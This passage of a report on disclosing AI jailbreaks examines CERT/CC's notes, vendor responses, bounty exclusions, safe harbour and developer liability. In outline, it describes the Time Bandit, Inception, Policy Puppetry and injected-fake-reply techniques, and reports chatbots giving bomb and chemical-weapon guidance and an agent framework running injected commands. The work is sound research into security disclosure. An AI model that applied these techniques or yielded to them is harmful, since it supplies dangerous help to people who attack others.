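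The only mitigation BleepingComputer could identify was that ChatGPT deleted the offending prompts, and CERT/CC had also seen this happen. CERT/CC normally tries to verify a report before it accepts a case, so ChatGPT may already have been deleting these prompts before OpenAI heard from CERT/CC. If so, journalists could see no change that resulted from the disclosure, though BleepingComputer acknowledged that it might be unaware of other changes OpenAI had made. "Mitigated" may be accurate in the weak sense that the jailbreak had become somewhat harder to use, but most readers would take the word to mean more.

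OpenAI had apparently dealt faster with an earlier ChatGPT-4o jailbreak, which a researcher named Figueroa disclosed through a Mozilla bug bounty. SecurityWeek's journalists could not reproduce that jailbreak when they wrote about it, and concluded that OpenAI had patched it. A few failed attempts are weak evidence, but the case suggests that OpenAI could sometimes block a particular method before press coverage began.

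Time Bandit never received a CVE ID, and its only identifier is CERT/CC's own number. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks. CERT/CC can assign an ID when a vendor declines to, but it did not do so here and gave no reason. This made little difference to ChatGPT's users, but anyone who uses the CVE list to study how often AI products fail will not find this case there.

CERT/CC revised the record on 27 July 2026, about a year and a half after publication. The new version links to an essay that Kuszmar had published two weeks earlier. The sentence about mitigation is unchanged, and the record still has no CVE ID.

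### How much the notice changed

Kuszmar had failed to get a response from OpenAI, and so had BleepingComputer in December. CERT/CC got one within its normal deadline. Its involvement may also have helped BleepingComputer, which had a statement from OpenAI by the time its article appeared. The holidays or a change of staff might explain the change, but the obvious difference is that a federally sponsored coordinator was about to publish. CERT/CC has no power to compel anyone, so prompting a vendor to respond is roughly the effect one would hope for.

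Whether ChatGPT became safer is much less clear. heise online observed that methods like Time Bandit were "nothing new". In the same week, SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* covered Time Bandit alongside jailbreaks of models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another technique in that article had succeeded 65% of the time, on average, against eight models in the autumn of 2024. SC Media cited a report by the security company Pillar Security, which put the overall success rate of jailbreaks at about 20% and the average length of an attack at 42 seconds. Someone who wanted forbidden help from a chatbot had many other methods to try, so even a perfect fix for Time Bandit would have been a small obstacle.

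Publication also had a drawback. CERT/CC described the method in enough detail for a reader to attempt it while it still worked, and the note recommended no action for users. The harm was probably slight because so many jailbreaks were already in circulation, but the warning was also less valuable for the same reason.

The best reason to report a single jailbreak, even when the general problem has no solution, is that individual fixes can add up. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Kela found that some older jailbreaks still worked on DeepSeek's model but no longer worked on ChatGPT. OpenAI had evidently blocked them over time, while DeepSeek's model remained easier to attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also believe that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Time Bandit is not a good example of this, since nobody outside OpenAI confirmed a fix.

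A public notice can also reach developers the finder never contacted. Kuszmar had tried Time Bandit on Google's Gemini, where it had limited success and produced less specific answers. The note lists OpenAI as the only vendor. Google's engineers could still have read it and tested their own model, though there is no public sign that they did.

Reaching OpenAI once did not establish a lasting channel. Kuszmar's second report through CERT/CC covered several companies, and that April CERT/CC (2025) again listed OpenAI's status as "Unknown", with no statement. Other finders later had similar trouble. InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026) reports that Mindgard, a British start-up, told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT produce violent images. Mindgard at first received only an automatic reply, and OpenAI acted after Mindgard went to the BBC. OpenAI said it had added further safeguards,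 but Mindgard then got around them by changing its prompt slightly.

A journalist's enquiry achieved nothing for Kuszmar in December 2024, so it is hard to say whether a finder does better with the press or with a coordinator. The BBC is much larger than BleepingComputer, and disturbing images are easier to turn into a news story than a chatbot's confusion about dates. A finder with a less vivid jailbreak probably needs CERT/CC more.

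Kuszmar came to want much more than a better way to report jailbreaks. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, the essay that CERT/CC added to its record, Kuszmar (2026) calls for companies to deploy language models more slowly and be more open about them. He also calls for large-scale research into their safety before society depends on them further.

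## Two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' models

Kuszmar's next jailbreak worked on chatbots from eight companies. Jacob Liddle reported a different one that worked on chatbots from seven of those companies. CERT/CC covered both in a single vulnerability note, VU#667211. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* came out on 25 April 2025, twelve weeks after the Time Bandit note.

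In Kuszmar's jailbreak, which he called Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the model behaves as though it had no safeguards. In Liddle's, the user first asks the model how it should not reply to a request.

CERT/CC lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral AI as affected by both jailbreaks, and Meta AI as affected only by Inception. Each jailbreak worked across services with "almost the exact same syntax". CERT/CC concluded that many popular AI systems share a systemic weakness.

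That inference is reasonable, but readers can't check it. CERT/CC names the services but not the models they were running, and gives no number of attempts or success rate. Its staff described testing Time Bandit themselves, but describe no such test here. It is also unclear whether Liddle's jailbreak failed on Meta AI or nobody tried it there.

### Who heard about it, and when

CERT/CC contacted five of the developers on the same day, 6 March 2025, and two more later.

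| Vendor | Service | Notified | Days until publication | Status for Inception | Status for Liddle's jailbreak | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not Affected | Unknown | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Google | Gemini | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Mistral AI | Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
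| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Meta | Meta AI | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| X | Grok | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft | Copilot | No entry | – | No entry | No entry | No entry |

CERT/CC's default 45-day disclosure period, counted from 6 March, ended on Easter Sunday, 20 April, and CERT/CC published the following Friday. Meta had a week less notice than the default, and X had little more than a third of the default.

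CERT/CC did not explain why it contacted these two later. It may have had trouble finding the right people, especially for Grok. CERT/CC names the vendor as X, the social network, whereas The Hacker News attributes Grok to the AI company xAI. It is also possible that nobody tried the jailbreaks on Grok until April.

A case has only one embargo, so a vendor that joins late gets only the time that is left. To give X its full 45 days, CERT/CC would have had to wait until 23 May, when the first five vendors would have had 78 days. Since Grok was a hosted service, X's 17 days could have been enough to block a known wording, but that is a short time to work out how to stop every variation on a story within a story.

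It is harder to understand why CERT/CC has no vendor entry for Microsoft, since it lists Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks. CERT/CC either never notified Microsoft or did not record doing so. Copilot relied largely on OpenAI's models, so CERT/CC may have expected any repair by OpenAI to fix Copilot too. But Microsoft adds its own instructions and safeguards, and would need to test the combination. The list of affected services also has a stray indent that puts Copilot under Claude, as if it were Anthropic's product. CERT/CC revised the note on 29 April without correcting the indent or its misspelling of Kuszmar's name.

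### Changes that nobody described

Under "Solution", CERT/CC writes that various affected vendors have provided statements and "altered services to prevent the jailbreak". The vendor entries on the same page barely support this. Only DeepSeek's contains a statement, and CERT/CC says it has received none from the other six vendors. DeepSeek promises to keep improving its model's protection but does not mention any change it has already made. CERT/CC also refers to "the jailbreak" although its note covers two, so it is unclear whether the vendors had dealt with Kuszmar's, Liddle's or both.

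CERT/CC presumably had some basis for the sentence. A vendor can tell CERT/CC's staff about a change without filing a formal statement, as OpenAI seems to have done over Time Bandit. A vendor also has a fair reason to keep the details private, because describing a new filter helps people evade it. But it could confirm that it had made a change, and when, without explaining how the change worked.

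The note is of little use to customers. For example, a company choosing a chatbot for its staff cannot tell from the note which of the eight services were still vulnerable to either jailbreak.

### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek's statement came 21 days after CERT/CC contacted it. The report had apparently included an example in which the model revealed its "internal parameters" and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. DeepSeek replied that the model had made both up, so no real information had leaked. It considered the case "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability".

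DeepSeek may well be right about the leak. Models readily invent plausible text when asked for secrets, and usually only the developer can compare the result with the real prompt. A finder can ask again in several new conversations, and getting the same text each time is useful evidence of a leak but not proof. A finder who is unsure about a leak would probably do better to leave it out of the report, or at least to put the jailbreak first. Otherwise the developer can refute the leak and say little about the jailbreak.

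In the rest of its reply, DeepSeek more or less concedes that the jailbreak worked. It defines a traditional jailbreak as bypassing security restrictions "through specific contexts", which is a fair description of Inception. The page gives DeepSeek's status for Inception as "Not Affected", but higher up, CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the affected services. The two entries are consistent only if the jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's model and DeepSeek did not consider this a vulnerability.

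An attack that works on ordinary software usually counts as a vulnerability, but a jailbreak can work without the developer counting it as one. Whether the developer has changed anything is a third question, and a single status can answer only one of the three. DeepSeek based its "Not Affected" status on what counts as a vulnerability, but most readers will take it to mean that the jailbreak failed.

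The "Unknown" status has a similar problem. Meta and OpenAI both have it for Liddle's jailbreak, although CERT/CC lists ChatGPT as affected and does not list Meta AI. Someone who looked only at the vendor entries would not know that the evidence against the two companies was different.

The version for automated tools is worse because CERT/CC leaves out unknown statuses there, as it did for Time Bandit. A program that checked the structured fields would find only DeepSeek, the one vendor that had described the attack in writing as a jailbreak, listed as not affected.

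CERT/CC's two jailbreak notes contain eight vendor entries in total, and none is marked "Affected". CERT/CC could avoid this without adding new statuses by marking a service as "Affected" whenever it has good evidence that the jailbreak worked, and letting the vendor disagree in its statement.

### Low severity, but systemic

CERT/CC judges the jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own" but says that their systemic nature heightens the risk. It doesn't explain why it considers their severity low. The most likely reason is that one more jailbreak added little to what a determined person could already do. In its report on the note, The Hacker News mentioned other recent attacks on leading AI systems, including one in which the attacker inserts a made-up assistant reply into the conversation history.

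The word "low" is not based on a calculated score. CERT/CC's database record has no severity score and no CVE ID. The missing score means little by itself, since CERT/CC's lists show none for its other recent notes. But the usual scoring system, CVSS, would not have helped much, because it measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and gives a zero to any problem that harms none of these. A jailbreak could therefore get the same score whether the chatbot wrote a clumsy phishing email or gave useful help with a nerve agent.

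A jailbreak that works on eight companies' models is harder to get rid of than one that works on a single company's model. One repair is enough when only one company is affected, but here all eight have to make repairs, because users can move to whichever company is slowest. The jailbreak's wider reach does not make the answers more dangerous, since a person who wants forbidden help needs only one chatbot that will give it.

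Suppose each of the eight had a 90% chance of blocking a jailbreak before publication, independently of the others. The chance that all eight would block it is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so at least one service would probably still be vulnerable. With a 50% chance each, it falls to about 0.4%. These figures are only illustrative, but 90% looks optimistic, because CERT/CC had no formal statement from six vendors and no entry for a seventh.

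The companies train their models separately, so a jailbreak that works on all of them probably exploits a weakness they share, perhaps one that comes from how the companies teach models to follow instructions and play along with fiction. If so, blocking the jailbreak's particular wording would not fix the weakness.

CERT/CC and DeepSeek disagreed about what the jailbreak showed. DeepSeek was looking at its own model and saw another jailbreak of a familiar kind, while CERT/CC had reports about eight services and saw a pattern that would have been hard for any one developer to notice. But CERT/CC did not say what the shared weakness might be or recommend anything to the developers as a group, so its note would disappoint a finder who hopes a coordinator will turn a jailbreak into a common research problem.

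CERT/CC also warns that a well-known AI service can act as a proxy and hide what an attacker is doing. Outsiders see only traffic to a respectable company, but the developer can look at the conversation and close the account.

### HiddenLayer publishes its own

Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025), published on 24 April, the day before CERT/CC's note, covered a third jailbreak. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, had found and published this one itself. The technique, Policy Puppetry, combines role-play with text that looks like a policy document.

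According to SecurityWeek, HiddenLayer tried this jailbreak on models from eight developers and succeeded with all of them, though it sometimes had to make minor adjustments. Seven of the eight developers also appear in CERT/CC's note. The exception is the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen HiddenLayer tested. CERT/CC's note includes Grok instead.

HiddenLayer was more specific than CERT/CC about what it had tested, naming versions that included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, three generations of Gemini, and the Llama 3 and Llama 4 families. Version names are more useful to a developer than "ChatGPT", which covers several models at any given time. The list also includes downloadable models such as Llama, and Meta could not update the copies people already had.

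HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* gives vendors 60 days before the company publishes. The count starts when HiddenLayer discovers a problem or someone reports it to the company in writing, so any time it spends finding the right contact leaves the vendor with less. HiddenLayer may add 30 days if, for example, the vendor is in active contact and about to release a fix. If a vendor does not acknowledge the report within 15 days, HiddenLayer considers it unresponsive and publishes after 45 days. It can also publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting a serious problem, or if it thinks the potential for harm is severe. For vulnerabilities in its own products, HiddenLayer expects at least 90 days' notice from anyone who wants to tell others about them.

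It is unclear how HiddenLayer applied this policy to Policy Puppetry, because its announcement does not give the dates when it told the developers. At least one result cannot have waited 60 days, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, ten days before the Forbes article. HiddenLayer may have told OpenAI about the technique long before that, after testing it on older models. Developers now release models so often that a new one can easily come out during an embargo on a jailbreak.

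CERT/CC's record is patchy, but it lets outsiders see when most of the companies learned of the problem. CERT/CC also has no product to sell, whereas HiddenLayer sells security tools. SecurityWeek reports HiddenLayer's conclusion that models cannot monitor themselves for dangerous content and need additional tools like these. That conclusion may be correct, but readers have reason to want independent confirmation.

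Publishing alone lets a company like HiddenLayer control the wording and date and get the credit, without needing a coordinator's agreement. Developers are also more likely to read its email because it has an established name. Kuszmar did not have one, so a coordinator was much more useful to him.

HiddenLayer's announcement also came out while CERT/CC's embargo was still running. Inception and Policy Puppetry are different techniques, but both depend partly on the model responding within a fictional scenario, and someone who studied one might well develop something close to the other. An embargo restrains only the people who have agreed to it, and because jailbreaks need no special equipment or access, many other people may be working on similar ideas.

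### No more jailbreak notes by October 2026

Two of the seven notes that CERT/CC published between 14 January and 25 April 2025 were about jailbreaks. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists about 135 notes published after that, up to 1 October 2026, and none of their titles describes a jailbreak.

At least 16 of CERT/CC's later notes concern software flaws in AI products or in tools for building and running them. Five of these are about SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server. One, from March 2026, covers parts of SGLang that unpack incoming data unsafely, which can let an attacker run code on the machine. Vulners, a site that indexes security notices, also lists a CERT/CC note about Ollama, another program for running models. Someone who could upload a model to an Ollama server could read parts of the server's memory. Both flaws would exist however well the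 model refused dangerous requests.

Some of the 16 look more like jailbreaks. MS-Agent, for example, is a framework for AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. An attacker could put text into a chat prompt, or into other material the agent read, and the agent would run it as a command on the computer. The attacker uses ordinary language, as in a jailbreak, but the attack works because MS-Agent does not check commands properly before running them, and a programmer can add better checks. The attack also does a familiar kind of damage that a jailbreak does not, by giving an outsider control of someone else's machine.

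The note that comes closest to being a third jailbreak report is *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025). It describes how people can use Retell AI's service to create human-sounding voice agents and place fraudulent calls in bulk. The agents run on OpenAI's models, and Kriplani argues that Retell AI puts too few limits on them, so an attacker has little to get past. This report does not count the note as a jailbreak because it describes missing safeguards rather than a way around existing ones, but this is a close call, and a broader definition would include it.

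CERT/CC notified Retell AI 87 days before it published that note, and four similar companies about two months before. All five have the status "Unknown", and none supplied a statement. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reports that SGLang's maintainers did not respond during coordination, and that there was no patch when the note came out. Those were conventional software flaws, so the lack of formal replies about Inception may have had less to do with jailbreaks than with how AI companies and projects deal with CERT/CC in general. The big developers have less of an excuse, however, because they have far more staff than an open-source project.

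Several things could explain why no more jailbreak notes followed. Kuszmar contributed to both of the 2025 notes, so two in three months may reflect one persistent finder more than a trend. Other finders may never have heard of CERT/CC, as he hadn't until a journalist told him, or may have concluded from the two notes that reporting to it was not worth the trouble. CERT/CC may also have received more jailbreaks and either turned them down or coordinated them privately without publishing, neither of which would leave a public trace. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still reporting universal jailbreaks in 2026, so a lack of jailbreaks to report can be ruled out.

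## Developers that do not accept jailbreak reports

Kuszmar needed CERT/CC because he could not reach anyone at OpenAI. Direct contact should be quicker, since only the developer can change the model, but it often fails. Many AI companies publish no address for security reports. Most large developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, and a finder who writes to an address meant for jailbreaks may still get no answer.

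### A survey of 264 AI companies

The best evidence on how common this is comes from *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 264 companies' disclosure policies. A disclosure policy sets out which reports a company accepts, how to send them and what protection the finder gets. The study also appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026 as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a title that quotes Google.

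The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 (36%) of the 264 companies with AI products that they checked. The other 168 had at least an email address. About 40% of the 264 ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a formal programme that paid nothing. The researchers took the companies from product lists in nine AI categories that the market research firm Gartner keeps for business customers. They searched for each company on bug bounty platforms, in a directory of the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, and on the web, then checked its own site.

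Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among the 168 companies with a reporting channel, the share was 29%. Companies that provide AI models did better, with about half mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel.

Piao and colleagues then split what the 48 policies said about AI into 422 short passages. Two of them independently classified the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One researcher classified the rest. The passages contained 140 mentions of particular kinds of problem, each of which the company either accepted or excluded. These are some of the counts:

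| Kind of problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The figure for jailbreaks is therefore based on 11 mentions, and one more acceptance would have raised it from 27% to 36%. Hardly any of the 168 companies with a channel mention jailbreaks, so a finder usually has no rule to follow.

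The gap between jailbreaks and prompt injection is plausible despite the small numbers, because the two harm different people. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text takes over someone else's session and that person may lose data, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Piao and colleagues found that companies most readily accept AI problems that their policies describe by the security goal at stake, such as keeping users' data private (29 of 32 mentions). A finder whose jailbreak exposes another customer's data should say so at the top of the report.

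They also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The database relies heavily on the press and so over-represents newsworthy failures, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

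### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 companies into three groups. They call 46 proactive because these companies say how they want to receive reports about AI. Nine of the 46 actively encourage such reports and explain what they are looking for. Another 29 add AI products or problems to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, exclude AI issues from their bounties but offer another channel for reporting them, without a reward.

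The 115 silent companies accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI. They would not necessarily refuse a report about AI. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but has fixed some. 49 of the silent companies use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, where the submission form may offer AI categories even though the company has never said whether it wants AI reports.

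The restrictive group has 103 companies. Seven explicitly refuse AI reports, including Tripadvisor, which rules out attacks on its AI systems. The other 96 have no reporting channel. The researchers suggest that many of these may be start-ups that have not yet published an address, so "restrictive" seems a harsh word for them.

Grouping companies by how much they encourage AI researchers is not much help to someone with a jailbreak to report, because a company can welcome researchers and still not want jailbreak reports. The nine most encouraging companies include Google, which excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, and Microsoft, which typically does not pay for them.

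The study also measures companies' written policies, which may differ from what they do. It had no access to the rules of ten private bounty programmes and could not count reports that a company accepted under general wording.

### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Google has explained in the most detail why it does not accept jailbreak reports. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Second, Google pays only the first person to report a problem, and it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Third, a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be infeasible.

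A jailbreak can help someone build a weapon or run a phishing campaign that harms people who don't use the chatbot, even though it rarely harms the chatbot's other users. Duplicate reports are a real difficulty for a company that pays the first finder, but a company that accepts reports without paying for them does not have to decide who came first. The supply of jailbreaks may be endless, but Google pays for bugs in large programs, which never run out of them either.

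Brown and Jaycox also say that Google's staff have trouble reproducing reports, sometimes even those with a clear explanation and a video. The staff cannot tell whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem occurs only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the problem, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer can automate these attempts on its own model. Microsoft asks people who report problems in Copilot for the conversation's ID, which presumably lets its staff look up what happened.

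The hardest objection to answer is that jailbreaks are difficult to fix. OpenAI describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google says that fixing problems with content "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that abuse risks are often inherent to product features. A chatbot that can teach chemistry has much of what it needs to teach dangerous chemistry, and the developer cannot remove one ability without damaging the other. Microsoft advises its customers to assume that any generative model could be susceptible to jailbreaks and to limit the damage a jailbreak could do.

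Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim, replying in a single sentence, without success rates, that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both sides could be right, because a developer might retrain a classifier on a few new examples within days while the model behind it remains just as likely to answer. But this retraining requires examples of jailbreaks that currently work, which is a reason to accept reports.

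Piao and colleagues read such statements more critically, as an admission that companies are shipping products they can never fix, or at least not directly. They compare this to an old habit in the software industry, which the security researcher Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

Most of these reasons are better arguments against paying for jailbreak reports than against accepting them. Companies are also not reluctant to pay for reports of AI problems in general. Of the 33 bounty programmes in the Edinburgh study that publish their rewards for AI problems, nine pay more for them than for most conventional problems of similar severity, and four pay less.

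Volume is a better reason to be selective. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) counts nearly 10,000 reports for the year, of which the company paid for nearly 600. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something it shouldn't, so a developer that invited reports of every jailbreak would have to review many trivial ones, such as a chatbot swearing, to find a serious one, such as a chatbot giving information about nerve agents.

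### OpenAI's exclusion and Amadon's report

OpenAI (2023) launched its security bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards of $200 to $20,000 and Bugcrowd managing submissions. The program excluded model safety issues from the start, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported.

By July 2024, the rules of OpenAI's bug bounty listed jailbreaks first among the safety issues they excluded. Above and below this section, OpenAI told readers in capital letters to stop and not skim, probably because it had already received many such reports. It directed people who found these issues to an online form for feedback on model behaviour, and said its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. It made an exception for content issues with an additional security impact that it could directly verify, and said it might reward academic research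 on model safety in very limited cases.

In September 2024 a hacker and artist who uses the name Amadon got ChatGPT to give instructions for making explosives. The news site TechCrunch consulted an explosives expert, who confirmed that the instructions could produce a bomb (Paganini, 2024, *Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb*). Amadon reported the jailbreak through OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd. He was told that it was a model safety matter and did not meet the programme's criteria, and Bugcrowd invited him to report it elsewhere. OpenAI did not comment, according to GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack*.

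Bugcrowd applied OpenAI's rules correctly and told Amadon about another channel. The fault is in the rules, which put a chatbot that says "bad things" on the same list as one that explains how to do them. An expert had confirmed that the chatbot's answers to Amadon were dangerous, and nobody reported a similar confirmation for Time Bandit. Even so, Bugcrowd had no reason under the rules to treat Amadon's report as urgent.

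Two months later Kuszmar had the opposite experience and was referred only to Bugcrowd, which would presumably have sent him on to the form.

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty, for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. This bounty also excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finder with a serious jailbreak could try this route, but would have to show that it has a simple fix, which OpenAI has said such problems lack.

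### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Companies revise these rules often. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related policy changes since 2018, and more than 15 companies made changes in the first eight months of 2025. The large developers have since become clearer about jailbreaks, but not noticeably more willing to accept reports of them.

Google started a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. It excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report jailbreaks with the feedback tools inside its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

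Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gives the user no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Both are designed for complaints about a particular answer, and neither has a place to describe the method that produced it. That is fine for someone who comes across an offensive reply, but Google's engineers would need to know the method behind a universal jailbreak.

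Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, typically pays nothing for reports of problems with content, but finders can submit them through the same portal as security vulnerabilities by choosing the category "AI derived harm". Microsoft assesses their severity separately.

Microsoft tells finders to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public bounties do not accept jailbreaks. A finder usually can't tell which company's part of Copilot is at fault, so it would be best to report the jailbreak to both companies.

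Meta describes the reports it wants more clearly than those it rejects. On its scope page, it asks for "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. A jailbreak that only produces a harmful answer does not clearly fit that description, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the developers that explicitly exclude jailbreaks.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, at least names a destination. In a security contact file that was valid until June 2026, xAI sent conventional vulnerabilities to its bounty on HackerOne and jailbreaks to a separate email address for its AI safety team. On its safety page, xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company promises to "take every report seriously".

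Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that he received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper used the channel xAI had chosen for jailbreak reports, whereas Amadon had used one that did not accept them. Barton-Cooper got an automated reply and could not learn whether xAI had reproduced the jailbreak or how long it wanted him to keep quiet. A finder needs to know both before deciding when to publish. Someone at xAI may still have read his report, and the company may have changed something without telling him.

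Personal contacts at developers give researchers only limited help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, which most researchers cannot do. Even when findings come from Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, developers dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

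A jailbreak that works on several companies' models takes more effort to report. Anthropic, which does accept some jailbreak reports, asks finders to report separately to every affected AI company in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. For a jailbreak like Inception, that would mean writing eight reports, each under a different company's rules.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's rules, because the tester has to request things that the usage policy forbids. Mistral's policy seems particularly strict. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, concludes in *Security Violations and AI Safety Filter Circumvention* that anyone who tries to bypass Mistral's safeguards risks permanently losing their account, even if the model produces nothing harmful. It adds that the policy has no exception for authorised security research.

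Many companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not. But a safe harbour may cover only testing that the company has invited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a developer's protections may not clearly apply to jailbreaks if its security programme excludes them.

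In its *Terms & conditions*, Meta authorises people to test the security of products within the bounty's scope, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It says it will not sue researchers who follow the rules or report them to the police, and it waives conflicting terms of service for security research. However, a tester may not qualify if Meta does not regard a jailbreak as a security issue, and Meta decides in its "sole discretion" whether someone has complied.

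OpenAI went further in its 2024 rules by extending its safe harbour to research on model issues, although only some academic work might earn a reward. In return, researchers had to follow the rest of the policy, which required them to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release. OpenAI aimed to give that authorisation within 90 days. Researchers also had to disclose "unconditionally", which in effect meant without threats or other pressure to get a response.

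These conditions are hard to meet when reporting through a coordinator. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days and does not need the vendor's permission. A finder who took a jailbreak to CERT/CC, or who told OpenAI that publication would follow on a certain date, might therefore lose the protection. OpenAI might not be so strict, and it is unclear whether a confidentiality rule written for vulnerabilities applies to jailbreaks, which OpenAI says are not vulnerabilities. A cautious finder would still want to settle this before contacting anyone.

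Google is more relaxed about publication. Brown and Jaycox say that it asks for reasonable notice but does not try to control what researchers disclose: "we buy bugs, not silence". Google's rules on prohibited uses of generative AI also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. These allow security researchers to report problems through the feedback buttons, but the buttons have no place for describing a method.

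xAI did not include a safe harbour in its contact file, though its bounty on HackerOne may have separate terms. It did limit its own exposure. A participant with a legal claim over the programme could recover at most $200 in direct damages.

Most testers are probably more likely to lose an account than to be sued. Losing an account is still serious, because the researcher may then be unable to check whether the developer has fixed the problem. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so it does not stop a prosecutor or another developer from taking action. Someone who tests the same jailbreak on eight services therefore needs protection from all eight companies.

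### Does fear of liability keep developers quiet?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may have a legal motive for not answering reports. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because such a record could "later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If someone used a jailbroken chatbot to carry out an attack, a detailed reply to an earlier report would show that the developer had known about the weakness. When GZERO Media covered Amadon's case, it was unclear whether a developer would be liable for its chatbot's instructions.

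SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models, has been cited as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 and withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, as most large companies do, but not that any developer ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. Ignoring a report also carries legal risk. Barton-Cooper has a copy of his email to xAI and the automated reply, so if the jailbreak ever contributed to an attack, a plaintiff could argue that the company had been warned and did nothing. A lawyer might well therefore advise the company to investigate and keep a record of the fix.

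The argument better explains why developers don't set up channels for jailbreak reports in the first place, since a company without a channel receives fewer warnings and has less to explain later. But the record would look much the same if a small safety team had too many emails, and no published evidence distinguishes between the two explanations.

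## Bounties for universal jailbreaks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for one kind of jailbreak, a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of dangerous questions about biology. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was offering $50,000 for one and Anthropic up to $35,000. In return, researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which may stop them from telling CERT/CC or a second developer about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

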